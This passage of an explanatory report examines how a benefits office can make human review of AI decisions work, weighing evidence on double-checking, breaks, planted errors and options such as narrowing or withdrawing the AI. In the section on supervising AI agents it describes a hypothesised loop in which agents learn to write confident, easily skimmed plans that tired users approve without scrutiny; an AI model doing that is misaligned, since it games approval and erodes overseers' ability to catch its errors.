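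Later evidence is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found that double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. It also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors in giving medicines, partly because most studies had not established whether the second check was independent. *Tackling medication errors* also describes the overall effectiveness of double-checking as uncertain, and reports better evidence for computerised prescribing with built-in decision support.

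The second check is often weaker than its name suggests. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that some nurses verify everything independently, while others only confirm what a colleague has just told them. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse all hinder double-checking. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, staff caught or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards but carried out a median of only one of the seven double-check steps.

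Requiring two signatures can also lead each reviewer to rely on the other. The benefits office would probably do best to reserve second reviewers for a small number of serious refusals and to hide the first clerk's decision from the second. Using the same procedure on a random sample of cases would show how consistent its clerks are.

### Breaks and rotation

According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, EU rules limit airport officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray image inspection, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which officers with a high workload began to miss more planted threats after ten minutes. Their hit rate first dropped by 2%, then declined faster.

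This is reasonable evidence for breaks in intense visual work, but a benefits office can't use it to work out how long a clerk can read files reliably. The office could find out by planting errors in files at random times of day and comparing the share that clerks catch early and late in a session. If that share fell after two hours, clerks could then switch to telephoning applicants or answering appeals.

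Rotating outside auditors is instead meant to stop them getting too close to the organisation they audit. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors was in force when 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance. False reporting might have been worse without the limit, but rotation wasn't enough while factories still chose and paid the next auditor.

### Proposals for supervising AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI agents weakens the attention and skills people need to supervise them. It also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat a tired user's approval as a sign of success and train on it, agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that people approve without much thought.

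Their position paper collects many remedies but tests none of them. The table sorts some of the remedies by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Proposal | In the benefits office | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Clerks record a provisional decision first | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Audits of past decisions | A separate team re-reads random files | A field experiment in Gujarat, as part of a package |
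| Role separation | Nobody reviews a decision they gain from approving | Related to the Gujarat package, but not tested separately |
| Planted errors ("canaries") | Files with known mistakes | Airport data on measurement, not on whether they improve vigilance |
| Breaks and rotation between tasks | Shorter reading sessions | Airport data for image inspection |
| Regular practice without AI | Clerks decide some files unaided every week | Recommendation |
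| Tracking requests for evidence | Managers see whether clerks ask for more when stakes are high | A new proposal |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers may later use the data to judge performance. Clerks can also game the tracking by leaving files open to look thorough.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed canary could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But one miss is weak evidence that a reviewer's performance has dropped. A clerk who catches 60% of errors, whether tired or fresh, would set off the trigger on four tests out of ten. The office would do better to look for a fall in the clerk's catch rate across many tests.

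Breaks, role separation and planted errors don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time, which is a good argument for them. Training clerks to notice their own fatigue does depend on it, and a very tired clerk may notice only after others have.

### When review can't be made to work

Suppose the benefits office has given its clerks the full file, 15 minutes and simple override forms, and they still catch only 30 of 100 planted errors. The 95% interval for their catch rate is 22% to 40%, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. At that rate, they notice 3.6 of the 12 errors that reach them each day and get 3.2 corrected. If they also wrongly override 5% of the other 84 files, they add 4.2 errors, which is more than they correct, so applicants would be better off without the review.

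Green argues that if an agency can't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. If the office can't improve its AI soon, it can openly automate the decisions, narrow the AI's use or withdraw it.

**Automating openly** means ending the review, telling applicants that a machine decided, and moving the clerks to appeals and random checks. Green accepts decisions made mainly by an algorithm if the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little individual judgement, such as comparing verified earnings with a fixed limit. Each of the AI's 20 daily errors would remain until somebody appealed or a check found it. The office would also have to meet the legal conditions for automatic decisions.

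The office could **narrow the AI's use**, for example by letting it approve applications but never refuse them. If the AI would otherwise refuse 150 applications a day, clerks would decide those from the original documents without seeing its answer. At 15 minutes each, this would take 37.5 hours a day, so the office would need seven clerks instead of four. The change would prevent the AI's wrongful refusals, which made up 14 of the 20 daily errors in the earlier example. The clerks would make some mistakes, and the AI's wrongful approvals would continue.

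**Withdrawing the AI** is the right choice when the AI is unreliable and the decision depends on circumstances that no rule anticipates, such as an applicant who fled a violent home without documents. It is also right for uses that would be unjust even if the system were accurate. Green puts police facial recognition in this category. Withdrawal would be expensive here, because 42 clerks would have to read all 1,000 applications. The clerks would need testing too, since their unaided decisions could be worse than the AI's.

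Narrowing the review looks best for this office because it puts people's time into the decisions that can cost somebody their rent. If the office can't pay for three more clerks, it could automate refusals that follow from a fixed earnings limit, say in the letter that it has done so, and put its four clerks on appeals and on refusals that need judgement. Some applicants would wait longer for a decision, but the office would no longer be paying for review that makes the results worse.
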